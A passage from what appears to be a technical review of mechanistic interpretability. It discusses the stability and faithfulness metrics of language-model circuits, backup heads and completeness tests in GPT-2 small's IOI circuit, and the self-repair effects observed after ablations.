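Next, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. They measured the overlap between pairs of circuits by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that means about 72 shared edges. On average, a circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for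 calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. One comparison used a small Llama model and the task of completing a range of years, as in "from the year 1732 to the year 17". One version of the method returned a circuit with 28 edges and another returned one with 10, with an overlap of 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Yet the 28-edge circuit disagreed with the model on 19% of inputs and the 10-edge circuit on 20%. A researcher trying to explain the remaining fifth would start from a mostly different list of known parts depending on which version they had run.

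Such differences could arise either because several circuits explain the behavior equally well, in which case more data wouldn't single one out, or because the estimates are too noisy to find a unique circuit that does exist. Méloux and colleagues say that their results don't settle which explanation is right. They also note that their overlap measure gives every edge equal weight, so the circuits may share a small stable core even though their other edges vary.

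Wu and colleagues reduced the noise by changing how the method weights the gradients. Their circuits were always at least as stable as the older method's, and usually more stable. But they also found differences that better estimates wouldn't remove. When they searched for circuits on single prompts, GPT-2 small used different edges for different sentence templates, even when a person would say the task was the same. On subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

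This makes the patchy circuit from the invented example a realistic possibility. If a researcher averages edge scores over many templates, the edges that serve a rare template may have low averages and drop out. The circuit then fails on that template but works on the others. The shortfall in this case comes from a missing mechanism, and splitting the scores by template would reveal it. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task this way, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

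### What a fixed test can rank

A researcher could accept all of this and still defend the score. Weighing two objects on a badly calibrated scale shows which is heavier, and in the same way, testing every circuit with the same prompts, ablation and formula might show which circuit is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, built a shared test of this kind. They fixed the prompts and paired each one with an altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. They define faithfulness as

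f = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ],

where m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and altered prompts, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The formula gives 0 to a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 to a circuit that matches the full one. The IOI figure of 87% has no such baseline. If the fully ablated model had scored 1.0, for example, the same circuit would have recovered (3.10 − 1.0)/(3.56 − 1.0), or 82%.

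Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task, and others want every component that affects the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate metric for each purpose. Both cover a whole series of circuits, from very small ones up to the full network, with k as the proportion of edges in the circuit:

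CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the faithfulness score f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures deviation from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.3 at half of all sizes and 0.7 at the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as for a method that matches the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.3 instead of 0. CMD therefore detects deviations that cancel across circuit sizes, but it can't detect harmful and helpful omissions that cancel within a single circuit, because f would still be close to 1.

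The benchmark clearly separates good methods from bad ones. Randomly chosen circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75 in the language models, while the best methods scored 0.03 or less on IOI in all four models and about 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. On a harder set of school science questions, the best CMD was 0.18. Later work also uses the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on it, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a method with the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

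By definition, circuits with more than half of the network's edges make up half of the weight in CMD, and circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges make up a hundredth. A CMD of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that a small circuit recovers 97% of the behavior.

The ranking also depends on the metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with a rival, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The order reversed on CMD, where the new method averaged about 0.24 and MAttr about 0.92. The prompts and the ablation were the same, so the reversal came only from whether the metric rewarded or penalized overshoot.

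A fixed test also favors circuits found under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement value, then evaluated all the circuits with activations from the altered prompts. The circuits found with those same activations did best, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for a version of optimal ablation. The researchers expected this because that search most closely matched the evaluation. A method can therefore rank first because it suits the test, and a test with another ablation might put a different method first.

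The defense of fixed tests is still partly right, because they are useful for comparing search methods and reliably identify circuits that are no better than chance. Wu and colleagues also consider the score informative for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows. But we can't tell from a ranking why the best circuit falls short, and even the order can be misleading, since the naive IOI circuit beat a more complete circuit under the same test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit analysis, evaluates each circuit with six diagnostics and compares it with matched baselines, which is a sensible precaution.

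By itself, the IOI gap of 0.46 shows only that replacing the other heads with their averages lowers the mean logit difference on these templates. Either some of those heads carry useful information about the prompt, or their averages disrupt the remaining heads, or both. We can't tell from the gap whether one head or a hundred is responsible, or whether the logit difference drops on every prompt or only a few. A gap of zero wouldn't mean that the circuit is complete either, since the omitted heads may cancel each other out or duplicate what the circuit does.

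## Backup heads and the test for completeness

Wang and colleagues were checking whether they had missed any heads in the IOI circuit when they found some that duplicate part of it. Most roles in the circuit have several heads, so they wanted to know whether the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) were the only heads that copy the correct name to the output. To find out, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

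To find out what had taken over, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment that had identified the name movers, but on the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed very little in the intact model were now the main contributors. They kept the eight with an effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. They describe the cutoff as arbitrary and say that the exact choice of heads hardly affects the circuit's behavior.

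Before the ablation, the eight heads behave in different ways:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble the name movers. They attend to the correct name and raise its logit.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the logit of "John", the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, while the appendix has it writing negatively.

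So only half of the backups were weak name movers to begin with, and what the eight have in common is their effect after the ablation. Other heads changed too. Both negative name movers opposed the correct name less than before, and 10.7 even began to favor it. (Researchers disagree about why later heads compensate and whether the backups are really idle in the intact model.)

### Two paths joined by OR

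Wang and colleagues use an example to explain why a faithfulness score can't reveal such heads. Their model has two identical paths, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one works, like the invented network in which either P or Q was enough. It scores 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A circuit that contains only C₁ has no performance gap, and better prompts or replacement values wouldn't reveal C₂, because C₁ can do the whole task alone.

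The omission becomes visible when the researcher damages C₁ in both the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if it stays close to the full model after both lose the same heads. For a set K of heads in the circuit C, the incompleteness score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K, and M∖K is the full model without them. The score has to be small for every possible K.

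In the example, let the circuit be C₁ and K be all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 10. The incompleteness score is |0 − 10| = 10, the maximum. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the ordinary performance gap, |10 − 10| = 0. A faithfulness test therefore checks only one of the many sets K that completeness requires. If the circuit includes both paths, the incompleteness score is 0 for every K.

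The full model would pass this test too, since a circuit that includes everything can't differ from the model. Wang and colleagues therefore add a third criterion, minimality, which requires that removing any head in the circuit make a difference once some set of other heads is gone. All 26 heads pass, but some backup heads barely do. With the other name movers and the negative heads already removed, removing head 11.9 lowers the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

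Some later researchers measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model at once and checking whether the model can still do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested 75 circuits from the Pythia family of models this way, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for 69 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. This test would expose the missing path in the OR example. But a model also fails when it loses one indispensable part, so a circuit can pass the test and still leave out most of the mechanism.

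*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search for backups. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers ran the same automatic search on the rest of the model. In four models, no compact circuit found this way could do the task to any meaningful extent. They note that a backup could still be spread over many connections or be detectable only with different prompts.

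### What the greedy search found

Testing every K for the IOI circuit is impractical, because its 26 heads form about 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues instead tested random sets, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and sets built by greedy search. Removing random sets or whole classes gave only small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

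At each step, the search draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adds to K the one whose removal has the largest effect. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores. They write in the main text that each step maximizes the incompleteness score, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If they ran the appendix version, a search that directly maximized incompleteness might find higher scores.

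They list four of the sets:

| Heads removed | Their roles in the circuit |
|---|---|
| 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9 | One previous-token head, two induction heads, two name movers |
| 4.11, 5.8, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | One previous-token head, one induction head, one S-inhibition head, one name mover, both negative name movers |
| 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 10.7 | Both previous-token heads, one induction head, one negative name mover |
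| 2.2, 3.0, 5.8, 9.9, 10.7, 11.2, 11.10 | One previous-token head, one duplicate-token head, one induction head, one name mover, one backup name mover, both negative name movers |

Wang and colleagues say that these mixtures make it hard to interpret how the circuit is incomplete. The high scores can still be read as evidence that it is incomplete, because the definition covers every K, and for these sets the full model does something that the circuit can't. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for a difference of three logits averaged over many prompts, even though the search picked out the largest differences. So something outside the circuit must affect the result.

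On the other hand, a search for the worst case will find the combinations of heads whose removal the circuit is most sensitive to. The circuit already runs with 118 of the model's 144 heads replaced by their averages, and removing several more may disrupt the remaining heads in ways that never occur in the intact model. The naive circuit did worse than the full IOI circuit under random and class-wise removals, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search. The greedy search therefore gives little guidance about what to add to the circuit.

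The greedy scores show that the circuit is incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense, but not that it lacks one organized mechanism. The difference could be the sum of small contributions from many of the 118 omitted heads. The four listed sets do hint at some structure, since each includes at least one previous-token head and one induction head, which together help to detect the repeated name. GPT-2 small may have other ways of detecting it that the circuit omits. But the search favors heads that the circuit depends on, and removing the two previous-token heads is enough to cut the circuit's score from 3.10 to 1.31, so the search would often select such heads anyway. A researcher could test this by returning omitted heads to the damaged circuit and checking whether a few of them recover most of the difference. Wang and colleagues left investigating these sets to future work.

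### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundant paths also cause trouble for automatic searches. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in a circuit by how a component combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. They illustrate the gates with a tiny network in which two heads feed their summed output x into a function. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second outputs 1.5.

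| Gate | Function | Both heads active | One head active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

A researcher can test an input by noising or denoising it. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one input with its value from an altered prompt, or with zero in this tiny network. Denoising starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one input to its normal value. In the table, noising changes "both heads active" to "one head active", and denoising changes "neither active" to "one head active". Noising one input therefore changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate, while denoising one changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate.

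Most automatic searches use noising, and how much of an OR gate they miss depends on how they search. ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. It can remove the first input of an OR gate without harm, but the second then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps whichever input it tests second. Edge Pruning trains a mask over all the connections at once and also keeps one input, but which one depends on the mask's starting values. EAP estimates each connection's effect while all the others are intact, so it finds neither input.

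This arbitrary choice explains some of the variation between circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of Edge Pruning circuits differed by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. The gap was about 22 connections for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

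Researchers can also use both tests to sort the connections. Those found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. When Chen and colleagues did this for IOI, the OR gates nearly always combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. This pattern suggests that the categories reflect something real about the circuit.

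The proportions of the three gates are less informative because they depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning also found few AND connections. Chen and colleagues explain that ACDC keeps every connection above a threshold, whereas the other two methods favor connections with large individual effects. In their example, an AND gate with two inputs and an effect of 0.8 gives each input only 0.4. Sorting connections into gates also requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group. So we can't tell from these proportions how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

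Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. But the two kinds of circuit were similarly faithful, except with EAP, where using both tests clearly helped. We would expect this from the OR example, since a second path doesn't change the score while the first one works.

Even a search that uses both tests may miss a backup name mover. In Chen and colleagues' OR gate, both inputs are active from the start and the component needs only one of them, but a backup name mover changes its output after the name movers are ablated. A researcher has to compare the head's output before and after the ablation to detect that change.

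### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this comparison into a score. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, which for IOI is the three name movers. The method then ablates each other head u twice, once in the intact model and once after S has been removed. Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, and let z(A) be the logits after the ablation of the heads in A. The two effects of u are

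δ(u) = z₀ − z(u) and δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u),

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E[ δ(u | S) ] − E[ δ(u) ].

The size E of a change in logits v is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model assigns:

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ.

This is then averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a size of 0, as it should, since it doesn't change the model's probabilities. A head that matters just as much with the name movers as without them scores 0, however important it is. A backup has a positive score, and a head that matters less without the name movers has a negative one.

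Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be insufficient to find a backup. In their example, the model's logits include a pattern w with strength

q + (1 − q)b.

Here q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and b is the activation of a backup head, normally 1. Another head, n, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the logits. In the intact model q is 1, so the strength of w is 1 regardless of b. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. The same is true of n, so any score based on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect must be the same for both heads. Removing the primary set makes q 0, so the strength of w equals b. Ablating the backup now eliminates w, while ablating n still does nothing.

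The proof covers only these three measurements, taken for each head separately, and only a backup that is completely dormant. The IOI backups aren't completely dormant, since together they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Gong and colleagues also found two other clues in the intact model. The known backups tend to have large outputs on the same prompts as the name movers, and they attend strongly to the correct name. Either clue is enough to identify most of the backups, although using the second requires knowing what name movers do.

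Effects don't add because heads interact, and the change in a head's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u), is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers there are seven interactions: three with a single name mover, three with a pair and one with all three. The method measures their total without measuring each one, so interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

### How well it finds the known backups

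Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small and checked how high the eight known backup heads ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random rankings would average an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | When it measures the head | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact model | 0.603 |
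| Best gradient method (AtP*) | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Change in the AtP* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since AtP* does almost as well when it uses the same comparison. An AUC of 0.941 also allows many mistakes when only eight of 141 heads are backups. The eight highest-scoring heads included four of the known backups, and the top 20 included about six.

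The known backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any equally harmful ablation. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

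This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating any name movers. It contained five heads that look like name movers in their attention and weights but contribute little in the intact model, and three were known backups. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for ablation in the intact model. This largely answers the objection for GPT-2 small, but no other model has a documented list of backups.

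They also tested whether the heads they found could complete a circuit, using a narrower measure of incompleteness than Wang and colleagues did. They compared how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed:

D(C) = | [ F(M) − F(M∖S) ] − [ F(C) − F(C∖S) ] |.

If the model lost 0.3 and the circuit lost 0.8, D would be 0.5. A circuit without the backups had a D of 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest scores reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. These values can't be compared with the greedy score of 3.09, because Gong and colleagues always removed the same three heads instead of searching for the most damaging set.

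### Evidence from other models

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six families, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. Because these models had no known backup heads to look for, the researchers removed the primary set together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation scored highest, then measured the damage again with ten random heads in place of those ten. The high-scoring heads caused more damage than the random ones in every model, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

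These results are weaker evidence than those for IOI. Averaged across model families, conditional co-ablation scored 6.7, while the two gradient methods that use only the intact model scored 6.6 and 6.9. Damage is also a poor way to identify backups, since removing any important head does damage. Gong and colleagues make this point about IOI, where removing the heads chosen by AtP* did far more damage than removing the real backups, although none of AtP*'s choices was a known backup.

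Another of their tests measures compensation more directly. After removing a primary set, they held each remaining head at its intact output so that it couldn't respond, and measured how much further performance fell. They did this in GPT-2 small for four kinds of primary set, with three prompt formats each. The conditional score was positively correlated with this measure of compensation in 11 of the 12 combinations, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score therefore gives only a little information about which heads compensate outside the known IOI case.

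### Why half of the incompleteness remains

Adding the best eight heads to the IOI circuit lowered D only from 0.47 to 0.24. The documented circuit includes all eight known backup heads and still had a D of 0.30, so the method's failure to find four of them doesn't explain the remaining D.

A better explanation is that much of the compensation happens outside the backups. In the intact model, the three name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, the eight backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name movers were removed, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups gained about 1.1 and the other heads about 1.2, so slightly more than half of the compensation by heads came from outside the documented backups.

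Some of it may come from heads that, like the negative name movers, stop opposing the correct name. Such a head can help restore the logit difference while its own effect shrinks toward zero. Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by growth in the size of their effect, so it would place this head near the bottom. Heads outside a circuit can also substantially oppose the right answer in other tasks. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, and removing the late heads outside it improved the result because on balance they opposed that answer.

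Adding only the top eight heads also leaves out useful ones. When Gong and colleagues instead added the heads ranked 9 to 16, D still fell from 0.47 to 0.34. Some of the remaining incompleteness may come from the test itself, which fixes every head outside the circuit at its average. The added heads therefore can't receive the signals that those heads would normally send them when the name movers are removed.

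We also can't treat the remaining 0.24 as the share of the mechanism that is still missing. Gong and colleagues got a lower D of 0.18 by adding eight heads. They chose the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, without subtracting those heads' effects in the intact model. Only one of the eight was a known backup, and removing them along with the name movers changed the model's output quite differently from removing the real backups.

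## Self-repair as dormant mechanism, standing opposition or effect of the ablation

When the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small are ablated, other heads compensate, and slightly more than half of that compensation comes from outside the eight documented backup heads. A later component can compensate by taking over the ablated head's work, or because it had been opposing that head and now has nothing to oppose. The score can also recover when no later component changes its output, because the final LayerNorm rescales the whole residual stream. Researchers call all three effects self-repair, and whether self-repair points to a missing mechanism depends on which of them occurred.

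Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it with a subtraction:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If nothing later in the model responded, the two would be equal and self-repair would be 0. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Its output is replaced with one resampled from unrelated text, which has a direct effect of about 0, so ΔDE is about −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

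The same subtraction works for the logit difference in IOI. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, the name movers directly contributed 2.52, yet removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Self-repair was therefore −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, or 89% of their direct contribution. This is a net figure, since some later components may contribute less without the name movers, which would cancel part of the repair.

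### One number, three networks

Very different networks can have the same amount of self-repair. Suppose a head P adds 10 to the score, and a later component N takes P's output as input. Here are three versions of N:

| Version | What N adds | Score with P intact | Score with P halved | Score with P removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing counterweight | −0.7 × P | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Switched backup | 7 if P is below 2, otherwise 0 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
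| Graded backup | 7 − 0.7 × P | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |

Removing P lowers the score by 3 in every version, although P's direct effect is 10, so self-repair is always 7. But what a circuit containing only P gets wrong depends on the version. The counterweight lowers the score by 7 on every ordinary prompt, so leaving it out misdescribes the intact network. The two backups add nothing until somebody interferes with P, so a circuit without them describes the intact network correctly and only fails to predict what happens after the interference.

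An experimenter who only removes P entirely can't tell the last two versions apart. Halving P would identify the switched backup, because it wouldn't respond, while the graded one would add 3.5. The counterweight has the same slope as the graded backup but differs in that N's contribution is already negative in the intact network.

### Ablating whole layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

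For most layers, ablation did less harm than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would, even though later layers also lost part of their input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top-ranked token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less. This reduced erasure and larger contributions from attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network.

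Changes in attention made up more of the response when the researchers ablated earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure, and the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. So even on one kind of prompt, the same model contains parts that behave like backups as well as counterweights.

These experiments also help explain why self-repair exists. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was responsible for the backup heads in IOI. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so a network with redundant components would lose less performance from it. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and the model still compensates. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have encouraged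 redundancy in GPT-2, which was trained with it.

It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would devote parameters to protection against ablations that never happen in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss. Such an explanation is needed only for components that do nothing in the intact model, not for those that already oppose others on ordinary text.

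### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda made smaller ablations on more varied text, removing individual heads rather than whole layers and using ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For the smaller models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from token to token. Ablating a head did nearly as much damage as its direct effect would suggest for some tokens, while for others the compensation exceeded the loss and the model's prediction improved. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relationship to how much the correct logit changed when the head was ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely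 to have a single mechanistic explanation.

When self-repair is incomplete, a circuit search can still find the most important heads. It only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and these heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial compensation. Mistakes are more likely for heads near the cutoff. If the model compensates for 80% of the effect of ablating one such head and 20% for another, the search may keep the less important one.

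### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair comes from the final rescaling, LayerNorm, and requires no response from any head or neuron. LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head can shorten the vector, which reduces the divisor and enlarges everything that remains.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head that no later component can respond to. Before the ablation, the correct logit is R·L/S, where R is the residual stream and L is the direction for the correct token. The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, and the logit becomes (R + ΔH)·L/S′. Since ΔDE is ΔH·L/S, measured with the original divisor, the new logit equals (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives

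Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21.

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. More than half of the head's direct effect seems to have been restored, although every other component produces the same output as before.

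Ablating an important head usually does shorten the residual stream, because the head tends to write in the same direction as the other components that support the prediction. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. LayerNorm's divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They also tested a head in the model's last layer, where the MLP reads the same input as the attention heads and so can't respond to them. LayerNorm was the only possible source of repair, and zero ablation still sometimes raised the correct logit on tokens where the head had supported it.

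Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, divided the LayerNorm repair by the direct effect, and set results below 0% to 0% and results above 100% to 100%. Without these steps, a few extreme values dominated the average. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, not of the total self-repair, and they treat it as a rough indication that LayerNorm's repair is considerable.

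Rescaling should matter less for IOI. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so its effect on a logit difference is proportional to that difference. With a logit difference of 3.56 and the same 2% change, losing a direct effect of 0.5 would produce self-repair of only 0.02 × 3.06, or about 0.06. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding the LayerNorm divisors at their original values during the ablations. The known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling isn't the main cause of that growth. The average growth of the other heads fell below zero, and the method ranked the backups more accurately, with an AUC of 0.983 instead of 0.941.

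### Opposition that disappears with its target

The counterweight in the table above comes from Rushing and Nanda's illustration, in which a later component cancels 70% of an earlier one's contribution. They call the loss of this cancellation anti-erasure. To look for it in a real model, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each token, they then identified the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, although the layer as a whole usually supported the correct token.

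A few neurons often did much of the repair. After a head in Llama-7B was ablated, the single most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. About 40% of the neurons in the final layer also made small changes in both directions, which largely canceled out, although the sum of their absolute values was substantial.

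Rushing and Nanda therefore do not give an overall figure for the share of self-repair due to anti-erasure. On each token, the strongest neurons look like an organized mechanism, but nobody has found a short rule that predicts which neurons will act on which text, so describing the layer's total response is still close to listing the neurons case by case.

Attention heads can also oppose earlier components. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by McDougall and colleagues on a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of the token favored at that point in the computation. This is called copy suppression, because the head counteracts earlier heads that copy a token from the text. If an experimenter ablates the copying heads, the later head has no prediction left to suppress, so the correct logit falls less than expected. The two negative name movers in IOI behave this way. According to Rushing and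 Nanda, copy suppression explains only part of the compensation in IOI. The documented backup heads also raise their own support for the correct name, which copy suppression doesn't explain.

### A response in proportion to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues think self-repair has a single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to respond to an ablation are already coupled to the ablated part in the intact model, and the ablation only makes the coupling visible. On their dose scale, +1 is a component's normal value, 0 carries no signal and −1 is its value on the matched opposite statement. Varying the dose can show whether later components switch on at some point or change steadily.

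They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons, and replacing its values with those from a matched statement removed 53 to 57% of the margin.

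They then set the core to various doses and measured what later units contributed. These units were single neurons or similar directions in attention heads and MLPs, each of which always writes along the same vector. To measure a unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with its value on the matched statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose there, and recorded how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the margin rose, so the unit had been opposing the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

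E(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, own, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ measures how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. The fitted lines for one featured neuron in each model give these contributions:

| Model | Average margin in the intact model | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
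|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.8 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.8 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

All four neurons oppose the right verdict in the intact model, and the opposition shrinks as the core's signal weakens. The Gemma neuron supports the right verdict once the core's signal is fully inverted. The Qwen neuron still opposes it at that point, and supports it only when the core's signal goes well beyond its normal range. The neurons also differ greatly in importance. Replacing the Gemma neuron's activation after inverting the core reduced the remaining margin on true statements by 31%, while doing the same to the Llama neuron reduced it by 1.7%.

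Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and only then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines predicted these with a typical error of 9% of the unit's full range. A unit that stayed at its resting value until the core's signal fell below some level would have matched its line much less closely. Ahmad and colleagues point out that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the lines don't extend far.

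### Why the same component can look noisy

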